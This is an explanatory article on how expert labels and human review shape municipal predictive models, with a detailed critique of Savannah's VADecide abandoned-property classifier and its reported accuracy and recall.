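# Human-in-the-loop machine learning in city agencies: how expert labels and expert review change a model's decisions, and when they make them more reliable

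## How human judgement enters a city's classifier

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people help build or use a predictive model by labelling its examples, checking its reasoning, or reviewing its outputs. This is useful to city and county agencies because they have more properties, pipes, restaurants and families to look at than their staff can cover, and a model can rank them. New York City's child-welfare agency, for instance, handles about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality-assurance unit has time to re-examine about 3,000. Since 2018 a model has ranked open cases by the predicted chance of severe harm to a child, and the unit reviews those at the top. The reviewers never see the scores, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

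That annual list included 86 tools at 19 New York agencies in 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022, and few other cities publish such a count (Vital City's *AI and the City*, 2026). The total overstates the number of models that rank cases, because the list ranges from decades-old ambulance-matching software to ChatGPT (Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI*, 2026). Smaller places use AI in more limited ways. In a Wisconsin survey, 65% of city and village leaders used AI at least occasionally, but only 2% of users applied it to large, complex problems (WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage*, 2026).

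### A classifier for parcels

A city might have 10,000 parcels of land that may be abandoned and only enough inspectors to visit 1,000 of them this year. For a few hundred parcels, someone has already decided whether the parcel is abandoned, and that decision is the *label*. A supervised classifier is a program that compares facts about the labelled parcels, such as unpaid tax, code violations and police calls, and finds patterns that separate the abandoned ones from the rest. It then applies those patterns to the unlabelled parcels.

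One simple pattern is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as "Has the owner owed tax for more than three years?" and "Is there an open violation for an unsafe structure?" Many classifiers combine hundreds of these trees and give each parcel a score between 0 and 1. The city picks a threshold and flags every parcel that scores above it.

### Where staff can act

People shape a classifier well before anyone disputes its scores, first by defining what it should predict. "Abandoned" could mean that nobody lives in a building, that the building is unsafe, or that its owner has stopped paying tax, and each definition produces a different ranking. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024) regard the choice of definition as a policy decision that developers should not make alone in *Bridging the gap*, a review of predictive models in the public sector. In one of their examples,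 from the US tax authority, a model that predicts how much income a taxpayer has misreported distributes audits much more equitably than one that predicts whether the taxpayer has misreported any, even with no fairness rule built in.

Giving a model every available input variable can make its rankings worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed for arrests and crime in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. The same argument applies to parcels. Suppose a model learns to predict recorded code violations, which depend both on how decayed a parcel is and on how readily the neighbours complain, and suppose location has little to do with decay itself. If two parcels have the same number of past violations, the one whose neighbours complain more is probably in better shape, since it took fewer real defects to build up the same record. A model that includes neighbourhood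 as a variable will correctly predict more violations there, but wrongly rank that parcel as more decayed. The general rule is to leave a variable out if, with the other variables held fixed, it rises with the recorded outcome and falls with the true one, or the reverse. Because the true outcome is usually missing from the data, someone who knows how the records came about has to judge whether this is the case.

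Staff can also supply the labels. Four housing officials did this for the Savannah model that Liang, Brainerd and colleagues built (*Lessons from a human-in-the-loop machine learning approach*, 2024). *Judging facts, judging norms* finds that models trained on labels that record a fact (the grass is knee-high) classify differently from models trained on labels that record a verdict (this parcel breaks the code). A city that wants verdicts from its model should therefore ask labellers explicitly for a verdict.

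Labelling is slow, so the choice of parcels to send to experts matters. The simplest method is random sampling. *Uncertainty sampling* selects the parcels the model is least sure about, such as those with scores near 0.5, because labelling them is expected to improve the model more than labelling a parcel it already scores at 0.98. *Diversity sampling* selects parcels from different neighbourhoods and property types. Both save effort, but the resulting sample no longer represents the city, so testing the model on those parcels alone can give a misleading estimate of how well it performs on the rest.

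Once the model has run, staff can carry out a *review after prediction*: they read its decision rules, or go through its outputs looking for oddities. And they can *override* it, which means taking a decision that departs from its recommendation. How much room they have depends on the set-up. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation grades tools on four levels:

- **Informative:** the employee uses or ignores the output at will.
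- **Supervised:** the tool needs permission to act, as when a manager must approve a proposed inspection route before an inspector receives it.
- **Monitored:** the tool acts unless an employee overrides it.
- **Fully autonomous:** the tool acts with no employee involved, for example by enrolling every resident whose score passes a threshold.

The important distinction is whether human input changes the model or only the final decision. A new label can shift the score of every parcel in the city, including thousands that no official has considered. An override changes the decision for one parcel and leaves the model as it was, unless the city later uses the result as a training example. Review after prediction can do either, since staff might find a bad rule and retrain the model, or they might remove three addresses from the list and change only those three decisions.

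In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) draw much the same distinction between people who annotate data and the official who makes the final decision, and they worry about the official. An official with unlimited power to override the algorithm can undo the policymakers' goal in choosing it. In their experiment on a benchmark dataset, even an official who could change only a limited number of recommendations had a significant effect on the outcome.

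Expert labels and overrides also need different tests. To measure the effect of expert labels, an analyst can train one model with them and one without, and run both on the same parcels. The effect of overrides is harder to measure. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that an analyst can rerun a model on old cases but cannot observe how the same official would have decided the same case without the score. Randomised trials, in which some officials or cases get the score and others do not, are therefore especially important evidence.

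### Measuring the result

Say that 500 of the 10,000 parcels really are abandoned. The numbers below are invented.

| Selection | Flagged | Abandoned among them | Precision | Recall | Flag rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, short list | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Random, short list | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Model, long list | 4,000 | 450 | 11% | 90% | 40% | 2.25 |
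| Random, long list | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 40% | 40% | 1 |

*Precision*, or the hit rate, is the share of flagged parcels that turn out to be abandoned (300 of 1,000). *Recall* is the share of all abandoned parcels that the model flags (300 of 500). The *flag rate* is the share of all parcels flagged. *Lift* is recall divided by the flag rate, or how many times better the model does than random selection.

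In the two random rows, a city that picks 10% of parcels at random finds 10% of the abandoned ones, and a city that picks 40% finds 40%. Flagging every parcel would give perfect recall. Higher recall is therefore not evidence of a better model unless one knows how many more parcels the model flagged to get it. Lift corrects for this, but it also tends to fall as the list grows, because a decent model ranks its best candidates first. The fairest comparison is between models that flag the same number of parcels.

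*Accuracy* is the share of all parcels that the model classifies correctly. The short list correctly flags 300 abandoned parcels and correctly leaves out 8,800 sound ones, so its accuracy is 91%. A model that never flagged anything would score 95%, so accuracy alone is close to useless when the city is looking for something rare.

All of these measures depend on *ground truth*, the actual condition that makes a prediction right or wrong. Establishing it for a parcel means sending someone to look, which is expensive. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) point out that New York rates the condition of every street from 1 to 10, but only about once a year. In three years of city data, they found inspection ratings for only 5 types of problem, compared with residents' complaints for 139.

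Agencies therefore fall back on *proxy labels*, taken from an existing record that stands in for what they really want to know. They often use complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency line. A neighbourhood with few complaints may have few problems or few callers, and it is impossible to tell which from the complaints alone. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) centres on this difficulty. Balachandar and colleagues used inspections to distinguish the two. Among neighbourhoods in equally good or bad condition, those with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents complained more. On real data, predictions from a model trained on both complaints and inspections had a correlation with inspection ratings 5.3 times as high as predictions from complaints alone. Adding more complaints would not have achieved this, since they would have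 had the same bias.

Real inspections have their own problem, *selective labels*: the agency learns the outcome only for the cases that somebody chose to inspect, investigate or release. D'Amour ran into this as a consultant to a small-loans company. He could check whether borrowers repaid the loans that officers had approved, but he had no outcomes for applicants the officers had refused and the model would have approved. Suppose a model flags 1,000 parcels as abandoned, inspectors have already visited 600 of them, and 180 of those 600 were abandoned. The model's precision could be anything from 18%, if none of the other 400 are abandoned, to 58%, if all of them are. The 30% rate among the visited parcels may not hold for the rest, because the inspectors picked those 600 for reasons, some of which they never wrote down. One partial remedy is to use only inspections that were not prompted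 by suspicion. For rat inspections, Balachandar and colleagues tried to keep only the scheduled block-by-block rounds and drop the visits that followed a complaint.

Studies use the word *reliability* in two senses. It can mean agreement with independent evidence, as when Liang and colleagues call a model more reliable if it identifies properties that a field survey or postal vacancy records had also identified. It can also mean consistency, for example between two labellers who see the same parcel. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) uses the second sense and warns that consistent measurements may not be valid, although very inconsistent ones cannot be. For example, two officials who both treat an uncut lawn as proof of abandonment will agree, wrongly, that an occupied house with an uncut lawn is abandoned.

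*Robustness* means, roughly, that a model's performance does not depend on one data source or one period. Liang and colleagues call a model robust if it does not rely on a single variable to find properties. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) defines robustness more broadly, as normal functioning across a wide range of conditions, including unexpected ones, and uses "reliability" for steady performance under known conditions. In city work, the most common threat to robustness is change over time. New York's child-welfare agency retrained its severe-harm model partly because changes in policy and practice had made newer cases differ from older ones.

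### Why a person can help, and why a person can hurt

The best reason to add a person is that people have information the model lacks. An inspector may have heard that the owner of a boarded-up house is in hospital and coming home in May. Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, call such facts "unknown knowns", which are within the official's scope but outside the machine's. A person without extra information can still help by making different mistakes from the model. If the model misses crumbling houses whose owners pay their tax, and the inspector misses tidy houses that stand empty, each can catch the other's misses. When the pair does better than either alone, researchers call this *complementarity*.

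On a yes-or-no question, an override either corrects the model's error or introduces a new one, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are corrections. That standard is demanding when the model is good, because an official who overrides the model on a hunch will usually change a right answer to a wrong one. The break-even point is different if missing a house is worse than making a wasted trip.

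*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and measured effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The most important factor was which of the two was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

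One experiment in that set illustrates the point, using the same design for three tasks. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, and the pooled experiments may not resemble the work of a housing department. A follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same overall pattern in 420 newer papers (0.53 and −0.35). It covers only generative AI, so the older analysis is more relevant to a classifier that ranks parcels.

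Officials add noise when two of them label near-identical parcels differently, or when one labels differently later in the day. More labels can average out some of that noise, but not a shared bias. If the staff who label the parcels, the staff who review the results and the records themselves are all biased towards the same few neighbourhoods, no check will detect the problem.

Reviewers can also rely on a model's advice too much or too little. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions; experience reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error of discounting advice that is right. Fischer-Abaigar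 and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two: letting users adjust a recommendation makes them more willing to use it but tends to make the decisions less accurate.

Splitting the work may avoid some of this. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a clear gain. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, though the comparison was exploratory and other features of those experiments could explain it. A city divides the work in a similar way when it uses the model to choose which 1,000 parcels to visit and has an inspector judge each one on site.

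## Savannah: training a model on 300 properties labelled by housing officials

In 2019 voters in Savannah, Georgia, a city of nearly 150,000 people, approved $10 million to buy and redevelop at least 1,000 abandoned, blighted homes over ten years. The programme, called 1K-in-10, aims to turn the abandoned properties into affordable housing, according to the City of Savannah's *Housing Services* page. The city's housing department estimated that each blighted property costs the public $1,300 a year in mowing, litter, illegal dumping, boarding-up and demolition, according to Friendly Cities' *Savannah Blight, Civic Data Science for Equitable Development*, the web page of a Georgia Tech project that set out to help the city find such properties.

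Progress has been slow. The city acquired 80 properties under the programme between 2022 and October 2025, according to a presentation to the city council (City of Savannah, *Housing Savannah Action Plan & Savannah Affordable Housing Fund*, 2025). In 2025 it acquired six, at about $22,900 each, against a goal of 40 (City of Savannah, *Housing Savannah Action Plan*, 2025). Even at 40 a year, acquiring 1,000 properties would take 25 years. The goal for 2026 is 25 properties, and the city had acquired none by the end of February (City of Savannah, *Housing Savannah Action Plan*, 2026).

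Before it could buy any properties, the city had to know which ones to consider. Taubman College's *Liang helps create innovative model to identify abandoned properties* (2024) reports that in 2019, 1,319 properties had code violations that pointed to severe physical decay, and 1,404 had at least three years of unpaid tax. Neither group is a list of abandoned homes, since a family can live in a house with three years of unpaid tax, and an absent owner can pay tax on time for a house with no roof. To train a supervised classifier, the city needed a dataset that recorded whether each parcel was vacant, abandoned or deteriorated (VAD), and it had none.

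Liang and colleagues made such a dataset by hand for 300 of 5,372 candidate parcels and called the resulting model VADecide. Two of the four authors, Brian Brainerd and Tara Hicks, worked in the city's housing department.

### Building VADecide

The team began by interviewing officials about how they decide that a property is VAD, and used the answers to choose the model's variables. If an official says she checks whether anyone has kept paying the tax, for example, the model can use the tax column in the county's records. But if she says she can tell from the curtains, a model trained on city records can't learn this, because no column describes them. Interviews like these therefore also give the team an early idea of what the model will miss.

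The team then chose which parcels to label by combining random, uncertainty and diversity sampling. Uncertainty sampling needs a model that has already scored the parcels, so it cannot choose the first batch, but random sampling can. Used alone, uncertainty sampling may also select only one kind of hard case, such as sixty overgrown lots on the same few streets, because the model's predictions are equally uncertain for all of them. Diversity sampling spreads the labels across different kinds of parcels. Researchers in Flint, Michigan, applied uncertainty sampling to buried water pipes, where each label requires an excavation. A label in Savannah took only an official's time, but the team still stopped at 300, or 5.6% of the candidates.

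Four officials did the labelling from a spreadsheet that listed each parcel's attributes. One labelled 150 parcels and the other three labelled 50 each.

The officials therefore judged properties from their records rather than by inspecting them. Unless an official happened to know the address, they had roughly the same information about a parcel as the model would have. Their labels added a way of weighing that information. For instance, an official might think that two years of unpaid tax means little on its own but a great deal alongside an open violation for an unsafe structure. VADecide had to learn this weighing and apply it to the 5,072 unlabelled candidates. It may well do so more consistently than a person who has reached the hundredth row of a spreadsheet. But neither the officials nor the model can tell from the spreadsheet that a house is empty if its record is clean.

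### Finding labels that conflict

Before training the final model, the team used decision trees to look for parcels that resembled each other but had different labels.

A program grows a decision tree by trying many yes-or-no questions and keeping the one that best separates the labels. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the group labelled VAD. It is 0 when every label is the same and 0.5 when the group is split evenly. Suppose 100 of the 300 parcels are VAD, so the impurity is 0.44. The program tries the question "Has the owner owed tax for more than three years?" The answer is yes for 100 parcels, 80 of them VAD, and no for the other 200, 20 of them VAD. The two groups have impurities of 0.32 and 0.18, with an average, weighted by size, of 0.23. If no other question gives a lower average, the program keeps this one and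 repeats the search inside each group. The groups at the ends of the tree are called its leaves.

Two parcels in the same leaf have given the same answers all the way down, so the tree treats them as alike. Here is an invented pair:

| | 12 Oak Street | 40 Pine Street |
|---|---|---|
| Years of unpaid tax | 4 | 5 |
| Open code violations | 2 | 2 |
| Police calls in the past year | 0 | 1 |
| Official's label | VAD | Not VAD |

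If the tree splits on more than three years of unpaid tax, then on any open violation, then on more than three police calls, both parcels meet the first two conditions but not the third. They end up in the same leaf with opposite labels, and the officials can discuss why the labels differ.

In Savannah the officials discussed such cases and relabelled the properties. The right fix depends on why the labels differ. The official who labelled Pine Street may have misread a row, in which case the label should change. He may instead know that the owner took out a building permit last month. Then both labels are right, and the model needs a new variable for recent permits. The hardest case is a disagreement about what VAD means, for example whether a house with a failing roof and a family living in it should count. Once the officials settle that, they need to review every parcel the decision affects,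 because the tree will have flagged only some of them.

The check's results depend on how many questions the program allows in the tree. A tree with enough questions can separate almost any two parcels, so no conflicts appear, while a tree with only two will group parcels that any official would tell apart. The check also cannot catch errors that all four officials share.

Relabelling makes the labels more consistent, which helps a model that has only 300 of them, but it can also make the model look more accurate than it is. A decision tree picked out the conflicts, so relabelling tends to remove the cases that a tree-based model would get wrong. The model's accuracy against the revised labels then goes up even if those labels are no truer than the originals, so it is important to test such a model against evidence that the labellers did not produce.

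The final model was a random forest, a common method that combines hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is trained on its own random draw of the labelled parcels, with repeats allowed, so with 300 labels a typical tree is trained on about 190 different parcels. At each split, where a tree divides the parcels by one variable, the program chooses that variable from only a random handful. Both steps make the trees differ from one another. Changing a few of the 300 labels can change a single tree's first split and everything below it, but the average of several hundred varied trees is much steadier. Nobody can read several hundred trees, whereas officials can follow a single tree from top to bottom, so it makes sense to use single trees for the discussion and a forest for the predictions.

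### The rival model

To see how much the officials' labels helped, Liang and colleagues also trained a "simple" model that used the city's existing records of code violations as labels instead.

The team left code violations out of this model's inputs. Otherwise the model would have learned the rule "VAD if the parcel has a violation", which matches the labels perfectly but is useless. Without violations, it has to learn what else the cited parcels have in common, such as unpaid tax, and can then flag parcels that fit the same pattern but have no violation. Every such parcel counts as a mistake under the model's labels, but some may be the most useful finds on the list, because they are decaying properties that no inspector has cited.

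VADecide was more accurate than the simple model, but the officials' labels may not explain the whole difference. The simple model was trained on different labels and also lacked data on code violations, which are probably among the best signs of a decaying building. A third model, trained on the officials' labels but without code violations as an input, would have shown how much of the difference came from the labels alone.

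### What the officials learned from the review

The officials also reviewed the model after it had run. The most important finding from this stage was that residents of poorer neighbourhoods, and of neighbourhoods with a larger Black population, made fewer calls to 311.

The most likely explanation is under-reporting, which Balachandar and colleagues also found in New York. It is hard to believe that there are fewer problems, because Friendly Cities describes blight in Savannah as falling on residents who are already marginalised. Under-reporting would harm the simple model most, because its labels are recorded violations, which depend partly on who complains.

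Hand labels do not automatically solve the problem, because the officials were reading a spreadsheet with the same gaps. Officials can treat an empty complaints column as missing information if they know that residents of that street rarely call the city, but otherwise they will take it as a good sign. Finding the gaps at the review stage is also too late for the labels, unless the officials go back and revise them. Comparing call rates across neighbourhoods before anyone labels a parcel would be better, and it requires no model.

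Liang told Taubman College that the method helps experts reflect on their own approaches and on "where human discretions should remain". The experts may have kept this benefit even though the city did not adopt VADecide for the long term. By November 2025 the city was using written criteria to choose candidates in one neighbourhood, Cuyler-Brownville. According to the city's presentation to the council, 173 properties there met the criteria for vacant and blighted, and 147 of these did not yet belong to the city, its land bank or their partners.

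At the 2025 rate of six acquisitions a year, the programme would take more than 24 years to acquire those 147 properties, so finding candidates no longer looks like the main obstacle. The city planned to take 51 properties in the neighbourhood by eminent domain (compulsory purchase), and 32 of them belonged to heirs. Acquiring such properties involves clearing their titles, which a better classifier would not speed up.

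### How far the labellers agreed

The shares of 150, 50, 50 and 50 add up to 300, so two officials probably labelled few, if any, of the same properties. Yet Liang and colleagues report that two experts labelled some properties differently. Perhaps a second official also labelled a few properties, or the differences emerged when the officials discussed similar cases. The paper's main text gives no statistic for agreement, so readers can't tell how often the officials would have disagreed.

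This matters because one official supplied half of the labels. If she defined "deteriorated" more strictly or loosely than her colleagues, VADecide learned mostly her standard. Comparing the share of parcels that each official labelled VAD would be only a rough check. If the true share is 30%, chance alone can shift the share in a batch of 50 by about 13 percentage points in either direction, even when the team assigns parcels at random.

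The usual remedy is an overlap sample, a set of parcels that two or more people label independently. Suppose two officials, Ana and Ben, both label the same 50 parcels:

| | Ben: VAD | Ben: not VAD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: VAD | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Ana: not VAD | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 14 | 36 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. That sounds good, but two people who labelled at random would also agree quite often, simply because most parcels are not VAD. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

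κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Ana labels 32% of the parcels VAD and Ben 28%. By chance they would both choose VAD 0.32 × 0.28 = 9% of the time, and both choose "not VAD" 0.68 × 0.72 = 49% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so Ana and Ben reached about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With only 50 parcels the estimate is imprecise, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.79.

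Kappa also depends on how common the label is. Suppose that in another set of 50 parcels, Ana and Ben agree that one is VAD and 45 are sound, and each labels two more VAD that the other labels sound. Their raw agreement is higher, at 92%, but kappa falls to 0.29 because they would be expected to agree almost as often by chance. Kappa also depends on which parcels are chosen. Uncertainty sampling picks borderline cases, on which people probably disagree more than usual, so a kappa from those parcels would understate the officials' consistency across the city.

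An overlap sample would have shown the Savannah team how often its officials agreed and whether their disagreements followed a pattern. If Ben matches Ana's labels only 80% of the time, a model that imitates Ben perfectly will score 80% when tested against Ana's labels, and more data or a better algorithm will not change that. In the first table, the ten disagreements split six to four, which looks like noise. A split of ten to nothing would suggest that Ana has a broader definition of VAD, which a conversation could fix. The officials would need to label the overlap sample before discussing any cases, because agreement reached through discussion is weak evidence of how they would label the next parcel on their own.

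Measuring agreement between the officials need not have taken any extra work. If all four had labelled the same 20 parcels and divided the rest among themselves, the same 300 labels would have covered 240 parcels. With more than two labellers, one can calculate kappa for each pair or use a version such as Fleiss' kappa. The model would have had 60 fewer parcels to learn from, but that seems worth accepting to find out how reliable the other labels were.

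### Asking for facts or asking for a verdict

Labellers can agree perfectly and still answer the wrong question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Aparna Balagopalan, a computer scientist at MIT, and her colleagues tested what happens when people label facts and a program then applies a rule to them.

They made up four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule named three features, any one of which broke the rule. The pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, the team gathered 2,000 photographs or comments that arguably had at least one of the features. They recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

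One group ticked which of the three features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any tick as a violation. A second group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked features to justify the decision. Twenty people from each group labelled each item, so every rule had 40,000 judgements of each kind.

The fact-based method produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should logically give the same result, since a dog breaks the pet code exactly when it has one of the three features. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. People judging the rule were also less likely to see 11 of the 12 features. The two methods gave significantly different results on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, including 63% of the meals on which labellers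 disagreed most about the facts.

Missing context did not explain why the first group's answers differed from the verdicts. "High skin exposure" means different things at the office and at a party, so the researchers told a third group what setting the clothes, meals, dogs or comments were for, still without giving them the rule. Their answers also differed from the verdicts. Asking for the verdict before or after the features made no significant difference, and neither did asking about compliance instead of violation. In an interview with MIT News' *Study*, Balagopalan said, "Generally, normative decisions are more lenient." The researchers suspect that people treat a wrong verdict as a more serious mistake than a wrong description, because it might harm someone such as the dog's owner, and so give the benefit of the doubt in close cases, though they did not test this directly.

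The team trained one model on factual labels and another on people's verdicts, then tested both on new items, using people's verdicts as the right answers. Under every rule, the model trained on facts was less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% noise to the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For the forum comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1%. Training the small model on verdicts instead of facts improved it by 5.5%, although with so few comments the results varied a good deal from run to run.

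The test favours the model trained on verdicts because it scored answers against verdicts. That is fair if users ultimately want a verdict, as they do for blight in Savannah. The City of Savannah's *Community Redevelopment Tax Incentive Program* (2009) counts a property as blighted only if it meets at least two of six conditions, such as an unsafe or abandoned structure, or repeated illegal activity that the owner should have known about. The property must also be conducive to ill health, the spread of disease, infant mortality or crime in its immediate surroundings. It can never be found blighted on appearance alone. A finding of blight raises the owner's property tax, and an owner who asks for a hearing can make the city prove its case.

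VADecide avoided the most obvious version of the mistake because the attributes came from existing records and the officials gave an overall judgement on each parcel, instead of ticking boxes for a program to combine. In that respect, the officials were closer to the people who saw the rule.

It is less clear which judgement the officials thought they were making. An official who takes VAD to mean "worth sending an inspector" will include doubtful parcels, because a mistake wastes only one trip, but one who takes it to mean "the city should buy this, by force if necessary" will leave them out. The decision trees would show that two such officials disagreed about a row, but not why. The third group in the experiment suggests that telling labellers about the setting is not enough. The instructions should name the decision, for example "Would you put this parcel on the list for acquisition?",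 and ask for reasons afterwards.

The written criteria in Cuyler-Brownville are closer to the fact-based method. For one part of the neighbourhood, the City of Savannah listed records under each legal condition. For example, it put boarded windows and open violations for trash and overgrowth under inadequate ventilation, light, air or sanitation. This is a sensible way to draw up a list for people to examine, but the experiment suggests that a model trained on labels made this way would call more properties blighted than the city's officials would.

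That prediction is uncertain because the people in the experiment were online workers judging photographs and comments, with no expertise and no stake in the result. The researchers told MIT News that they wanted to repeat the experiment with expert labellers such as doctors or lawyers. The gap could be smaller for housing officials, who regularly apply blight rules and may already have the verdict in mind when they record a fact. It could also be larger if years of facing owners at hearings have made them cautious about verdicts. A city could test this in a small trial by randomly assigning half of its labellers to tick conditions for a set of parcels and the other half to say whether the same parcels are blighted.

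## Savannah: whether the hand-labelled model was more reliable

Liang and colleagues report that VADecide had "a higher prediction accuracy" than a model trained without human input. Xiaofan Liang, the lead author, told Taubman College that the result was "a more reliable method for managing assets in a municipal setting". VADecide found more than three times as many of the decayed properties that city staff had identified in a field survey. But it also flagged about three and a half times as many properties overall, so finding more of the decayed ones doesn't clearly show that it was more reliable.

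The field survey covered 890 parcels in a few neighbourhoods. The housing department judged 192 of them to be vacant, abandoned or deteriorated (VAD): 81 parcels of land and 111 structures. The team compared this survey with VADecide and with the "simple" model, which was trained on records of code violations.

| | Field survey | Simple model | VADecide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties identified as VAD | 192 | 377 | 1,309 |
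| Test accuracy, land | – | 90.72% | 93.33% |
| Test accuracy, structures | – | 92.95% | 87.69% |
| Agreement with survey, land | 81 properties | 14.81% (12) | 60.49% (49) |
| Agreement with survey, structures | 111 properties | 22.52% (25) | 63.96% (71) |

### Accuracy on land and on structures

VADecide was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the simple model on land and 5.3 points less accurate on structures, so the claim of higher accuracy holds only for land. Structures made up 837 of the 1,309 properties that VADecide flagged.

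Both gaps come from small samples. VADecide's percentages correspond to 98 of 105 parcels of land and 171 of 195 structures classified correctly. The samples add up to 300, the number of parcels the officials labelled, so the team probably scored each labelled parcel using a version of the model that had not trained on it. On land, VADecide led by fewer than three parcels, and the simple model's 91% accuracy is well within a 95% confidence interval for VADecide's accuracy, 87% to 97%. On structures, the interval is 82% to 92%, just below the simple model's 93%, which also has a margin of error.

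Across land and structures, VADecide was right on 269 of the 300 parcels, or 90%. The simple model would have scored about 92% on the same mix.

These scores would not be comparable even with a larger sample, because the two models were scored against different labels. A prediction from VADecide counted as correct if it matched an official's label, while one from the simple model counted as correct if it matched the record of code violations. For example, an official might label a house with a collapsed porch VAD because its record shows unpaid tax and police calls, even though no inspector has ever cited it. If both models flagged that house, VADecide's prediction would count as correct and the simple model's as wrong.

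Each accuracy score therefore measures how easily a model can predict one kind of label from the city's data. Some labels are easy to predict because they are rare. VADecide's test may have been unusually hard, since uncertainty sampling picks borderline parcels, or unusually easy, since the officials had already relabelled some of the parcels that confused a decision tree. It is unclear which effect was larger.

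### How many surveyed properties each model found

The field survey is a better test because it compares both models with the same list of properties. "Agreement" with the survey must mean recall (the share of the surveyed VAD properties that a model flagged) rather than precision (the share of a model's flags that the survey confirmed). VADecide flagged 472 parcels, so a precision of 60.49% would require about 286 confirmed properties, but the surveyors identified only 81.

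Across land and structures combined, VADecide found 120 of the 192 properties, a recall of 62.5%. The simple model found 37, or 19.3%. This gap is far too large to be luck, and it is the best evidence for calling VADecide more reliable.

But a longer list finds more properties even if it is no better than a random one. Lift, which is recall divided by the share of parcels flagged, takes this into account:

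| | Simple model | VADecide |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed VAD properties found | 37 of 192 | 120 of 192 |
| Recall | 19.3% | 62.5% |
| Parcels flagged | 377 of 5,372 | 1,309 of 5,372 |
| Flag rate | 7.0% | 24.4% |
| Expected finds from a random list of that length | 13 | 47 |
| Lift | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Both models did a little over two and a half times as well as random selection. The simple model's lift is slightly higher, but it is based on only 37 finds, so its 95% confidence interval is wider, at about 2.0 to 3.6, compared with about 2.3 to 2.8 for VADecide. On this measure there is no sign that either model was better.

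VADecide may still be the better model. Lift usually falls as a list grows, yet VADecide's lift was nearly the same as the simple model's on a list three and a half times as long. A random 377 of VADecide's 1,309 properties would be expected to include about 35 of the surveyed properties, almost as many as the simple model's 37. In practice, a city would take the 377 with the highest scores. If surveyed properties were even moderately more common among those than in the rest of the list, they would have included more surveyed properties than the simple model's list of the same length.

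The team could also have lengthened the simple model's list by lowering its threshold. To match VADecide, the simple model would have needed to find another 83 surveyed properties among its next 932 candidates, a lift of 2.5 on properties it had initially ranked too low to flag. That seems unlikely, so VADecide probably ranked properties somewhat better, though by much less than the gap between 62.5% and 19.3% suggests. Reporting each model's recall at several list lengths, such as 100, 400 and 1,300, would have shown how much better.

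### What the lift calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that both models scored the same 5,372 parcels. If the simple model had scored only 3,000 of them, for example, its flag rate would have been 12.6% and its lift only 1.5.

The calculation also assumes that the few surveyed neighbourhoods represent all of Savannah, because the recall figures come from those neighbourhoods while the flag rates cover the whole city. Cities tend to survey places where they expect to find blight, and a model will probably flag a larger share of parcels there. If VADecide flagged 40% of the parcels in the surveyed neighbourhoods, its lift there was 1.6. The simple model's lift could also shrink, by more or less than VADecide's.

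The survey could have made the second assumption unnecessary. Surveyors judged 698 of the 890 parcels not to be VAD, and each of those that a model flagged was a false alarm. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of false alarms, and the model's precision depends heavily on it. If VADecide flagged 105 of the 698, then 120 of its 225 flags in the surveyed area were right, a precision of 53%. If it flagged 279, only 120 of 399 were right, or 30%, and a housing official checking every flagged parcel would have to check 174 more to find the same 120.

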